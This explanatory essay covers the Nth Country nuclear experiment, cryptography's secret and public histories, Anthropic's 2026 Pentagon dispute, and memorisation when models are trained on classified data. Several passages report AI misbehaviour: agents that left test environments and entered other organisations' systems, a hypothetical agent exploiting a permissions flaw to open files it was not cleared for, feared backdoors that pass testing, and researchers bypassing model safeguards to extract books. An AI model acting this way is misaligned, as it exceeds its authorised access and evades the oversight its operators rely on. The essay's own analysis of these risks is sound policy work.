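The National Security Archive (2025), a Washington research institute that collects declassified records, has reconstructed how the experiment worked. Livermore chose two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. None of the three had designed weapons before. The laboratory asked them for a credible design with a "militarily significant" yield, so that even a few of these weapons would give a small nation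 real influence in its foreign relations.

The physicists could use only open literature and had to avoid any contact with classified information. They could ask for unclassified technical help, including computing. A committee of Livermore staff followed their work but communicated with them only in writing, because an expert's raised eyebrow in conversation might have told them they were on the right track.

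All three held security clearances, although they were barred from using classified information. Under the Atomic Energy Act, any weapon design they produced would be classified as soon as it existed, so they needed clearances to know their own results. The government still withholds the list of public works they consulted, presumably because it would show others which ones are useful.

The laboratory expected the experiment to take a year, but it took three. The team had a rough design by the end of 1965 and a final one in 1966. In April 1967 it submitted the design to a "hypothetical test", in which Livermore's experts judged whether the weapon would have worked. The work took about three person-years.

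Dobson and Selden spent months briefing the laboratories, the CIA, the State Department and other agencies, in the style of a television news programme, before they heard the verdict on their design. According to Dobson, James Frank, the veteran weapons designer who introduced the briefings, then told them their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", roughly on the scale of Hiroshima. Dobson recalled this decades later, and the government has blacked out the official conclusions on whether the design was practicable. But the laboratory treated the experiment's success, and its use of only unclassified sources, as unclassified at the time.

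When someone asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested that they could not. Livermore hired selectively, and these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. Unlike the scientists at Los Alamos, they knew from the start that a bomb was possible, and they could read twenty years of published work on explosives, shock waves and reactors. The government had released much of that work for civilian and scientific purposes.

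Three people could design the bomb, but the design was only a small part of what an Nth country would need. The team estimated that a reactor and processing plants for the plutonium would cost about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year for fuel and the wages of several hundred people. These estimates assumed that the country had explosives plants and workshops.

### Tacit knowledge

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that much of what a bomb-maker needs to know is tacit knowledge that a written design leaves out. Their evidence comes from the history of Los Alamos, interviews with weapons designers and the record of how the bomb spread.

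In May 1942 Oppenheimer thought that about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. That autumn a colleague drew up plans for a laboratory of 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later Los Alamos had a technical staff of about 3,000. Most of the physics was clear by early 1943, but the engineering was far harder than the physicists had expected. Staff had to develop new ways to shape metals, cast explosives and set off many charges at the same instant.

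The designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed in later decades had much better computers but still relied on experience to decide when to trust a calculation. One said a new designer took five years to become useful. Another had tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook but gave up. Written specifications did not fully determine what the factories made either, because workers learned to fill gaps in them.

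Some countries struggled to build a bomb even with a detailed description of one. The Soviet team had a description of the American bomb from Fuchs, but the team's leader, Yulii Khariton, recalled that his staff still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. US officials have alleged that China gave Pakistan a complete design that China had already tested. One official reportedly said that having a cookbook doesn't mean you can bake a cake on the first try. If Pakistan did have the design, its work was still slow.

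MacKenzie himself sets out much of the evidence against the argument. Weapons designers had a reason to stress hands-on experience, because they were resisting a ban on nuclear tests. Most of them had worked on advanced weapons with little margin for error, whereas a simple bomb can tolerate more mistakes. Every foreign programme in his comparison that is known to have tested a bomb seems to have succeeded on its first attempt, which is surprising if success depends on skills that only earlier bomb-makers have. Livermore's first two tests failed in 1953, although its staff could read the Los Alamos files. Those failures are weak evidence about copying, because Livermore had tried a different kind of design.

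Machines can also replace skills that people once had to learn. By the 1990s a government could buy computers as fast as those in the American weapons laboratories of the early 1970s, along with textbooks and much specialised equipment. Iraq bought many such items in the 1980s and had enough trained staff to use them. The purchases made building a bomb easier, but Iraq still had none when the Gulf War began in 1991.

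The Nth Country Experiment fits this argument better than it first seems to, because it tested only design, the stage at which books help most. Its three designers never had to cast a part or machine plutonium. Their success is good evidence that secrecy can't keep the basic design of a bomb from capable physicists for long, and it counts against any strong claim that designing a simple bomb requires learning from an experienced designer. But it doesn't show that the three could have built a bomb or known whether it would work. They depended on Livermore's experts to judge that, and the experts' knowledge came from real tests. A country without such experts would have to explode the bomb to find out or rely on its physicists' judgement.

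Secrecy about designs is therefore weaker protection than it appears, while control of materials and experienced people is stronger. MacKenzie and Spinardi infer that if all designers retired without training successors, nuclear weapons would in a limited sense be "uninvented", and a state that wanted them again would have to relearn much of the work. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) includes this loss of skill among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse. For a state that takes custody of a project, this loss is a risk, and it can happen even if the state keeps every document.

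### Encryption discovered twice

Two people who want to exchange coded messages traditionally need a shared key, a secret number used to encode and decode them. They have to share it in advance, for example by courier. Armies and embassies could do this at great expense, but it would have been impractical for millions of strangers on a computer network. Public-key cryptography solves the problem by letting people agree on a secret over a line that anyone can tap.

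James Ellis, an engineer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, showed in a secret paper of January 1970 that this was possible in principle. He got part of the idea from a wartime American report on protecting telephone calls by having the listener add noise to the line and then subtract it. Ellis realised that the receiver could take part in the encryption, so the sender might not need a secret key. He did not have the mathematics to make it work.

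Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had just joined GCHQ, found a method in 1973. It uses the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but finding those primes from their product is very hard. By his own account, he solved the problem in about half an hour at home, where security rules prevented him from writing it down. His colleague Malcolm Williamson looked for a flaw and in 1974 found another method, based on raising numbers to powers.

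Alice and Bob can do a key exchange of this second type with small numbers. They agree publicly on 23 and 5, and then each chooses a secret number.

1. Alice chooses 7. She works out 5^7 = 78,125, divides by 23 and sends Bob the remainder, 17.
2. Bob chooses 3. He works out 5^3 = 125, divides by 23 and sends Alice the remainder, 10.
3. Alice raises Bob's 10 to the power of her secret 7. The result is 10,000,000, which leaves a remainder of 14 when divided by 23.
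4. Bob raises Alice's 17 to the power of his secret 3. The result is 4,913, which also leaves a remainder of 14.

Both now have the key, 14, and neither has sent it. The method works because (5^3)^7 and (5^7)^3 are both 5^21. An eavesdropper has seen 23, 5, 17 and 10, but needs to know which power of 5 leaves a remainder of 17 or 10 when divided by 23. With numbers this small, anyone can find the power by trying all 22 possibilities. If Alice and Bob replace 23 with a suitable prime number of 600 digits, nobody knows a practical way to find it on today's computers.

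GCHQ shared the discovery with its American counterpart, the National Security Agency (NSA), but did not use it. The calculations were slow and expensive on the computers of the time, and GCHQ already had ways to deliver keys.

Outsiders were working on the same problem by then. In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the general idea and the key exchange shown above. Williamson had described the same simple form in a secret note three months earlier. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found essentially the method that Cocks had found in 1973. It is now called RSA, after their initials. Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, had come up with a less efficient scheme in 1974.

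There is no evidence that any of the academics had help from a leak. They were responding to an obvious need, since businesses were starting to connect their computers. GCHQ had the general idea nearly seven years before the public did, and Cocks's method less than four years before. It may have lost more through secrecy than it gained. The academics' methods spread through banking and later the internet, and companies and other researchers improved them. GCHQ did not reveal its own work until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

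American officials had little success in stopping the spread of cryptographic ideas. In July 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned a professional engineering society that its members might break arms export law by discussing cryptography at an international meeting. The society held the meeting anyway. In 1978 the government used the Invention Secrecy Act to order George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin who had applied for a patent on an encryption device, to keep the device secret. It withdrew the order within months after protests. In both cases the researchers had worked out the ideas themselves, often at universities, and could explain them in a lecture.

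This is the clearest case of a secret that was an idea. A handful of people rebuilt it with some paper and no scarce materials. Many algorithmic secrets in AI are also ideas, including some behind the reasoning models that rival companies soon rebuilt, though testing an AI training method usually takes far more computing power than checking a proof.

### A codebreaking method that stayed secret for sixteen years

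Some ideas take longer to come out. In the early 1970s IBM, with advice from the NSA, designed a cipher that the US government adopted in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard, or DES. The cipher scrambles data partly by looking up values in eight fixed tables, and neither IBM nor the NSA would fully explain how they had chosen the numbers in them. Some academics suspected that the NSA had planted a hidden weakness.

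In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, who was by then at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, published differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack such ciphers. An attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the coded versions differ. One step in many ciphers combines each message with the key by writing 1 where their digits differ and 0 where they match. If the messages are 0110 and 0011 and the key is 1001, this step produces 1111 and 1010. The results differ in the second and fourth digits, just as the original messages did, so the attacker can follow the difference through this step without knowing the key.

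The tables are supposed to break up that pattern, but no table does so perfectly. Some differences in the input produce certain differences in the output more often than they would by chance. With enough pairs, an attacker can use this bias to work out parts of the key. The method broke several other ciphers, including early versions of the Japanese cipher FEAL. DES resisted the method surprisingly well. Biham and Shamir eventually found an attack on the full cipher, but it was impractical because it needed about 2^47 (140 trillion) chosen messages. They also found that small changes to the tables could make DES much weaker.

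That suggested its designers had known about the attack. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM team, confirmed in 1994 that IBM had known the method by 1974 and had chosen the tables to resist it. IBM kept quiet after discussions with the NSA, because explaining the tables would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers, and the United States would have lost its advantage. The NSA's involvement had strengthened the tables, although critics were right that the cipher's 56-bit key was too short to stay secure.

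The attack stayed out of the open literature for about sixteen years, even though the government had published the DES tables in 1975. That is nearly three times as long as Britain took to build its bomb, but the two periods are not directly comparable. Penney's team was working towards a known goal throughout, while for most of the sixteen years few outsiders had the skill to look for the attack. Academic cryptography barely existed when DES appeared, and researchers learned to break ciphers partly by practising on DES.

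An idea can therefore stay secret for a long time if few outsiders have the training or a reason to look for it. Outsiders rediscovered public-key cryptography sooner because computer networks had made the problem urgent and several groups were trying to solve it. The British bomb needed uranium, reactors and thousands of staff, which other governments could count, buy up or refuse to sell. A state that relies on keeping an idea secret usually has no such warning that others are close to rebuilding it. GCHQ learned that it had lost its lead when the academics published the method, by which time anyone could read it.

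## Commercial AI models on the US military's classified networks

The AI models that run on the US Department of Defense's classified networks are copies supplied by the private companies that trained them. Each company keeps the original weights and the methods for making the next version, and its contract may limit what the military does with the copy.

In 2026 a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over such limits became public. Anthropic's Claude was for a time the only large language model (an AI model trained on text to generate text) publicly known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks. The company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and kill people without human control. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and ordered Claude's removal. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether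 the Pentagon could do so.

### How a model reaches a classified network

The Pentagon assigns each cloud computing service an Impact Level based on the sensitivity of the data it may handle. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, Level 5 is the highest level for restricted but unclassified information, Level 6 is for classified data, and Level 7 is for Top Secret and other highly sensitive national security information. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes Level 6 more narrowly, as covering Secret data, and calls Level 7 a "semi-official term". An Impact Level determines where a model may run and what users may type into it, but the law and the company's contract determine what the military may do with the answers.

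Claude reached these networks through other companies. In November 2024 Anthropic, the data-analysis company Palantir and Amazon Web Services announced that US intelligence and defence agencies could use Claude inside Palantir's software. Anthropic supplied the weights, which ran on Amazon computers approved for Level 6. In March 2025 the Pentagon also began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, on partners' platforms.

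Suppose an analyst on such a network asks the model to summarize 200 Secret field reports. The model runs on a server inside the network, so the reports and the summary stay there and Anthropic sees neither. Answering her request doesn't change the model's weights, though training the model on the reports would.

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, contains the fullest public account of who controlled Claude. Judge Rita Lin took most of the technical detail from a declaration by Anthropic's head of public sector work. The declaration is one side's evidence, but the government did not rebut it.

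| Task | Who could do it for Claude on Pentagon systems |
|---|---|
| Train the model and supply the weights | Anthropic |
| Test a new version before use | The Pentagon and the cloud providers |
| Read users' questions | Not Anthropic |
| Watch for misuse | A tool on the network scored the risk of each prompt; it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores |
| Update the model | Anthropic had to train a replacement, which then needed approval |
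| Switch the model off | Not Anthropic, once the model was in place |

The Pentagon and Anthropic therefore depended on each other. The Pentagon could keep running an old version of the model even if Anthropic objected, but it needed the company to get a better one. Anthropic could withhold the next version, but its usage rules for a copy it had already delivered were enforceable only by contract. It had no technical means to enforce them and could not directly see whether the military followed them.

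Anthropic's influence came earlier, during training. Developers train models to follow certain values, which may lead the models to decline some requests. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no evidence in the record that the agency suspected malice.

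In January 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory announced that it would install OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer on its own site. It planned to move Venado to a classified network and share it with scientists from Livermore and Sandia, the other two US nuclear weapons laboratories. Because Los Alamos runs the machine itself, it relies less on outside companies for daily access than an agency that uses a commercial cloud, but it still relies on OpenAI for new models.

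### Agreements with eight companies

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put commercial AI on classified networks at Levels 6 and 7. The companies are SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements allow "lawful operational use", which is close to the wording Anthropic had rejected.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who runs the Pentagon's research and engineering, divided the eight companies into developers of open-source models, developers of proprietary models, and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. The military has the most independence with an open model, because it can usually run and alter its copy without the developer's help. The developer of a proprietary model can negotiate over what the military may do with it.

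The announcement did not mean that all eight companies' models were already running on classified networks. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies had contracts while others were still settling details. The Pentagon did not give dates for when users would have the models or say how much, if anything, it would pay. DefenseScoop could not establish whether every company had the necessary authorisation.

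Michael said the Pentagon had learned that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". With several suppliers, the Pentagon can more easily replace one that prohibits a particular use or raises its price. But this also puts more companies' products on the networks, and each new model needs its own security tests. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, welcomed the variety because users could compare the models' answers and learn how each one fails. She added that the military would have to train people not to trust the models too readily.

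The Pentagon already had a widely used AI platform, GenAI.mil, for unclassified information up to Level 5. It opened in December 2025, and the War Department says more than 1.3 million people used it in its first five months.

### The dispute over two uses

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's limits were already in force when the Pentagon's security agency gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and when the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The military's version of the usage policy was looser than the commercial one, and by January 2026 it permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations.

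The Pentagon and Anthropic began arguing in the autumn of 2025, when they discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

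Anthropic had a separate reason for each limit. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. An agency can lawfully buy or collect scattered facts about people, but until recently it needed a large staff to assemble them into profiles of everyone in a city. A model can do that work with far fewer people, so "lawful" surveillance may include much more than legislators expected. Amodei also said that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

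The Pentagon's main argument was that authority over military operations belongs to elected leaders and the officers under them, who answer for those operations. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over operational decisions. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. A commander under attack could not sensibly wait for a supplier to answer a call. Lin read the exchange as an offer to allow exceptions to the contract, and she found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any other role in operational decisions.

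The Pentagon's case is more persuasive for a product it can't easily replace. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's position, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical system. But the Pentagon could have declined to renew Anthropic's contract and bought from someone else, and nobody in the litigation disputed its right to do so.

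On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The threats were contradictory, since the label would treat Claude as a danger while use of the Act would treat it as indispensable. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

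The next day President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth went further and said no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Agencies acted within days. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had worked with Anthropic on testing models for nuclear dangers, told its teams to pause work that used the company's models.

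OpenAI announced an agreement for classified networks within hours of the break between the Pentagon and Anthropic. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility and then, after a backlash from staff and the public, added limits on surveillance like those Anthropic had wanted. If that account is right, the Pentagon was willing to accept some limits in writing, though two contracts with similar aims can differ in who interprets them.

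### What the Pentagon said it feared

The Pentagon needed a security reason to exclude Anthropic formally, and Michael gave one in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model could contain hidden biases or "backdoors" (concealed ways into a system). He also wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic had become hostile in the press.

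The technical evidence contradicted the first fear, because Anthropic could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government then changed its argument, telling Lin that its true concern was that Anthropic might tamper with a future version before delivering it, not that the company had real-time access.

This second fear is harder to dismiss because testers can only try a sample of the prompts users might enter. A model could behave well in every test and still fail in a rare situation its makers had chosen. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas said at a hearing in May that it hardly mattered whether the court looked at the current Claude or its successor, because AI three months later would be "totally different".

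But the same danger exists with every supplier of a model that nobody can fully inspect, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this way than other models. The difference was that the Pentagon distrusted Anthropic. Officials cited the company's public criticism and an incident in which an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in an operation. Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. An open disagreement about contract terms seems weak evidence that a company will secretly sabotage its product, since a saboteur would have more reason to accept the terms and keep quiet.

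The Pentagon's conduct also casts doubt on how seriously it took the threat. On 4 March, two days after calling the risk unacceptable in his memo, Michael told Amodei in an email about a new contract that they were "very close here".

### Two laws, two rulings

The Pentagon excluded Anthropic under two laws with similar purposes but different wording, so Anthropic had to challenge the exclusion in two courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

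Lin heard the California case, which concerned a procurement law, Section 3252. The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it or otherwise subvert it. On 26 March she issued a preliminary injunction, which blocked the government's measures while the case continued.

On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all of its claims. She held that Section 3252 is aimed at covert attacks, not at a company that openly insists on contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public statements, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand.

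She found that Pentagon rules require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but that Michael did so instead, while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He wrote his assessment one business day after Hegseth had announced the decision. The law also required Hegseth to explain to Congress why milder measures would not work, but she found that his letters to the committees did not discuss this.

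The second case, in the federal appeals court in Washington, concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The act's definition of supply chain risk covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" the product's design or operation. In April the court refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against having courts manage the military's supply of AI during a war.

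The appeals court ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the case depended largely on the meaning of the word "manipulate". Writing for the majority, Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks, and that the law does not require a bad motive. In a passage quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges said they had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the definition depended on what the company does, not on why it does it.

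Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "otherwise manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, because it appears beside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". At the May hearing she had called the Pentagon's action "a spectacular overreach". Her reading fits the purpose of the law better. On the majority's reading, as National Law Review points out, a software company could count as a supply chain risk simply because it can send out updates or cut off a customer who does not pay. Nearly every supplier of modern software can do one or the other.

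The two rulings conflict less over definitions than they first appear to, because the judges were interpreting different wording. Katsas accepted that Lin could reasonably find that Anthropic had no hostile motive. The courts disagree more sharply about the government's motive. Lin found that officials acted because of Anthropic's public criticism, while the appeals court attributed their actions to the contract dispute, noting that the Pentagon had kept working with Anthropic through years of public statements about AI safety.

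On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company argued that the decision exposes US firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former national security officials filed a brief supporting Anthropic, warning that no company could keep its safety commitments if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a supply-risk label (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

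The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question broad enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted a rehearing because the full court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The request still appeared to be pending in early December 2026. Until the full court acts, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work, but the appeals ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

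### Removing a model after people have come to rely on it

On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, a deadline that would have fallen on 1 September. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that replacing one model with another on the network is simple. Replacing the work built around the model takes much longer, because staff have to disconnect Claude from each tool separately and any new model must pass security reviews. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office can take the Pentagon months.

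Users also lose some of what they have learned. People who have worked with Claude for months know which prompts produce poor answers and which results need checking. This is tacit knowledge, like that of bomb designers, though far quicker to acquire. Much of it does not apply to a different model. Kahn worries that people will keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement makes different ones.

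Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that the Pentagon kept using Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. On 20 November an interviewer asked Michael whether the Pentagon was still using Claude. He said it was not doing so for "war activities" or for the tasks Anthropic refuses, which did not rule out other uses. He also said that Anthropic's terms prohibit battlefield management and weapons development. That is broader than the two limits in the court record, and Freedom Bunker's account gives no contract text to support it.

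### A model that can attack the network holding it

An advanced AI model can search software for weaknesses and write programs that exploit them. If it also has permission to run code, it may be able to attack the network it runs on. Earlier secret projects had to guard against spies and careless staff, but the things they guarded, such as plutonium and bomb designs, could not act on their own.

The government wants to use AI's cybersecurity skills itself. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, an earlier version of the Mythos 5 model that the Commerce Department restricted in June, and offered it for defensive cybersecurity work. Michael said in May that Mythos had particular abilities to find and patch software weaknesses. Breaking Defense noted reports that the National Security Agency was using it despite the ban on Anthropic. The agency is part of the Defense Department, which was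 removing the company's products elsewhere.

Separating a classified network from the internet makes it harder for a model or a human spy to send files out, but does less to protect one part of the network from another. Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with little supervision, is allowed to read the files of one secret programme. While looking for a missing document, it finds a flaw in the server's permissions and opens the files of a second programme. The agent has then breached the separation between the two programmes, even though every person involved followed the rules. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had left test environments and entered other organisations' computer systems.

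The way the military used Claude early on limited this danger. Kahn told Scientific American that the model worked more like a chatbot than an autonomous agent, appeared only in certain tools and was not connected to anything that could fire a weapon. Agents would remove some of those limits, and they are already common on the military's unclassified platform, where staff created hundreds of thousands of them in five months.

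Secrecy makes an agent's mistakes harder to investigate. On the Claude Gov system, the engineers who knew most about how the model could fail could not see what it was doing. The monitoring tool could record a risky prompt but not stop the model from acting on it. If an agent accessed the wrong files on a Level 7 network, officials would have to find the breach themselves, and the engineers who trained the model could read the logs only if they had clearances and a need to know.

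## Training a model on classified data and what the model retains

While Claude ran on the Pentagon's classified networks, it processed secret reports and answered questions about them, but its weights stayed as Anthropic had delivered them. In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing having AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Such training would leave traces of the secrets in the weights, and nobody yet has a reliable way to list what a trained model has retained or to remove a single item.

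### The plan reported in March 2026

The report relied on a US defence official who spoke on background and two people familiar with such operations. The Pentagon did not comment. The report's opening paragraphs, reproduced in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, describe a plan to pair a copy of a company's model with classified data in a data centre accredited for classified projects. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff with the right clearance might see it in rare cases. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, the Pentagon intended to test first how well models performed with unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images.

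The official expected the training to make models more accurate at certain tasks. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* suggests, for example, that a model could give better answers about a situation that resembles a past one the public never heard of. Engadget thought OpenAI and xAI were the likely partners because both had recently signed agreements with the Pentagon.

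The Pentagon's ownership of classified data does not settle who owns a model trained on it, because that model would also contain the work of the company that owns the original. The company could not take the trained copy back without taking the secrets too, so a contract would have to say who keeps the trained copy and who may alter it.

The Pentagon does not appear to have announced since then that any such training has begun. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents that the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. The contracts, which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025, let the companies receive briefings on missions and threats, as well as test datasets for military uses. They also mention "iterative refinement of frontier AI models". That phrase could cover training, but The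 Intercept reports no clause about training on classified data. The government blacked out its descriptions of the items it added later, so the lack of a reported clause is weak evidence either way.

Officials' public statements concern other systems. Fortune (2026) reports that ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's chatbot for unclassified military work, keeps users' data in its own environment and does not use that data for training. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, refers to "government-tuned" models on the same unclassified platform. A developer can tune a model for government users using only instructions and public documents, so the term doesn't imply that the model has learned any secrets.

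### Reading a document and learning from it

An organisation can give a model access to its documents without training the model on them, usually through retrieval-augmented generation, or retrieval for short. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) illustrates this method with an intelligence analyst who works on Iraq and wants the latest count of US warships in the Persian Gulf.

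1. The analyst types her question into a system that lets her search only the library of documents she has clearance for.
2. Software compares the question with an index of that library and picks out the passages closest to it in meaning.
3. The system passes those passages to a commercial model on a secure server, together with the question.
4. The model writes an answer from them. Many such systems then delete the session.

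If the analyst asks about Chinese weapons, the model can't give her secret information, because her library holds no secret documents on China and the model never trained on any. When she changes jobs, an administrator can remove her access the same day. If an agency withdraws a report, the administrator deletes it from the library, and the model won't use it in later answers.

The training software shows the model a passage, has it predict each next token (a word or part of a word), and slightly adjusts billions of weights to make the correct token more likely. After many passages, each weight reflects a little of many documents. The resulting file of weights has no separate entry for a classified report on warships that an administrator could delete, and no list of authorized readers to check before the model uses what it learned from that report.

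Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, told German that if everyone's assistant had learned all of an agency's secrets, "compartmentalization goes out the window". Raymond now runs a company that prepares documents for retrieval systems, so he benefits if agencies choose retrieval. But Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, raised the same problem in the MIT Technology Review report. According to Engadget's summary, he sees more danger in department staff seeing information they aren't cleared for than in secrets reaching the public.

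Retrieval has limits too, because the model can use only what the search finds, and some knowledge isn't in any one passage. For example, a model can learn what a camouflaged missile launcher looks like from ten thousand labelled images better than from any paragraph it could retrieve. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, called the choice a "Catch-22", because a model with too little information can't do its job and one with enough "knows too much".

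Retrieval does not stop every leak either. Someone may file a document in the wrong library, or paste an answer into a report with a wider readership. Security officers know how to investigate such mistakes, because they can check logs to see who opened which file.

### How much models memorise

A model memorises a passage when its weights store the passage in a form the model can later reproduce. One early test used "canaries", invented phrases that researchers added to the training data. *DOMBA* (2024), a paper on access control, explains that the researchers then measure how much more likely the model is to generate a canary than similar phrases that were not in the data. If a canary is the most likely of a million candidates, the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

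In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini, Ippolito, Jagielski and colleagues used a stricter definition, counting a passage as memorised only if the model reproduced it word for word when given the text just before it in the training data. By this measure, a model with 6 billion parameters had memorised at least 1 per cent of its training text. The memorised share was higher for larger models, for passages repeated more often in the training data, and when the model was given more of the preceding text. In a sample chosen to cover many levels of repetition, a tenfold increase in model size raised the memorised share by about 19 percentage points.

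Those models are now old and small. In *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (2025), Cooper, Gokaslan, Ahmed and colleagues tested newer ones by calculating how likely each was to reproduce a given passage. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, had at least an even chance of reproducing 50-token passages that together covered 42 per cent of the first Harry Potter book. For the original Llama model with 65 billion parameters, the figure was 4.4 per cent. The two are almost the same size, so size can't explain the difference. Meta trained the later model on about ten times as much text, which probably contained more copies of the book and more quotations from it. For *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel, the later model's figure was only 0.13 per cent.

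In January 2026, *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, by Ahmed, Cooper, Koyejo and Liang, reported how much of the same Harry Potter book four commercial models would reproduce in long, nearly exact stretches. The share was 95.8 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent for Grok 3 and 4 per cent for GPT-4.1. Claude and GPT-4.1 produced the text only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards. GPT-4.1 eventually refused to continue, so its low score doesn't mean that it had stored little of the book. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

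A model trained on a secret report once should not be expected to recite it at the rates seen for a bestseller with thousands of copies online. *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin, Guo and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to think about less famous text. The study trained hundreds of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Some of the training data were random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorising. The models could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. Once the training data exceeded that capacity, the models memorised less of each item and learned more general patterns.

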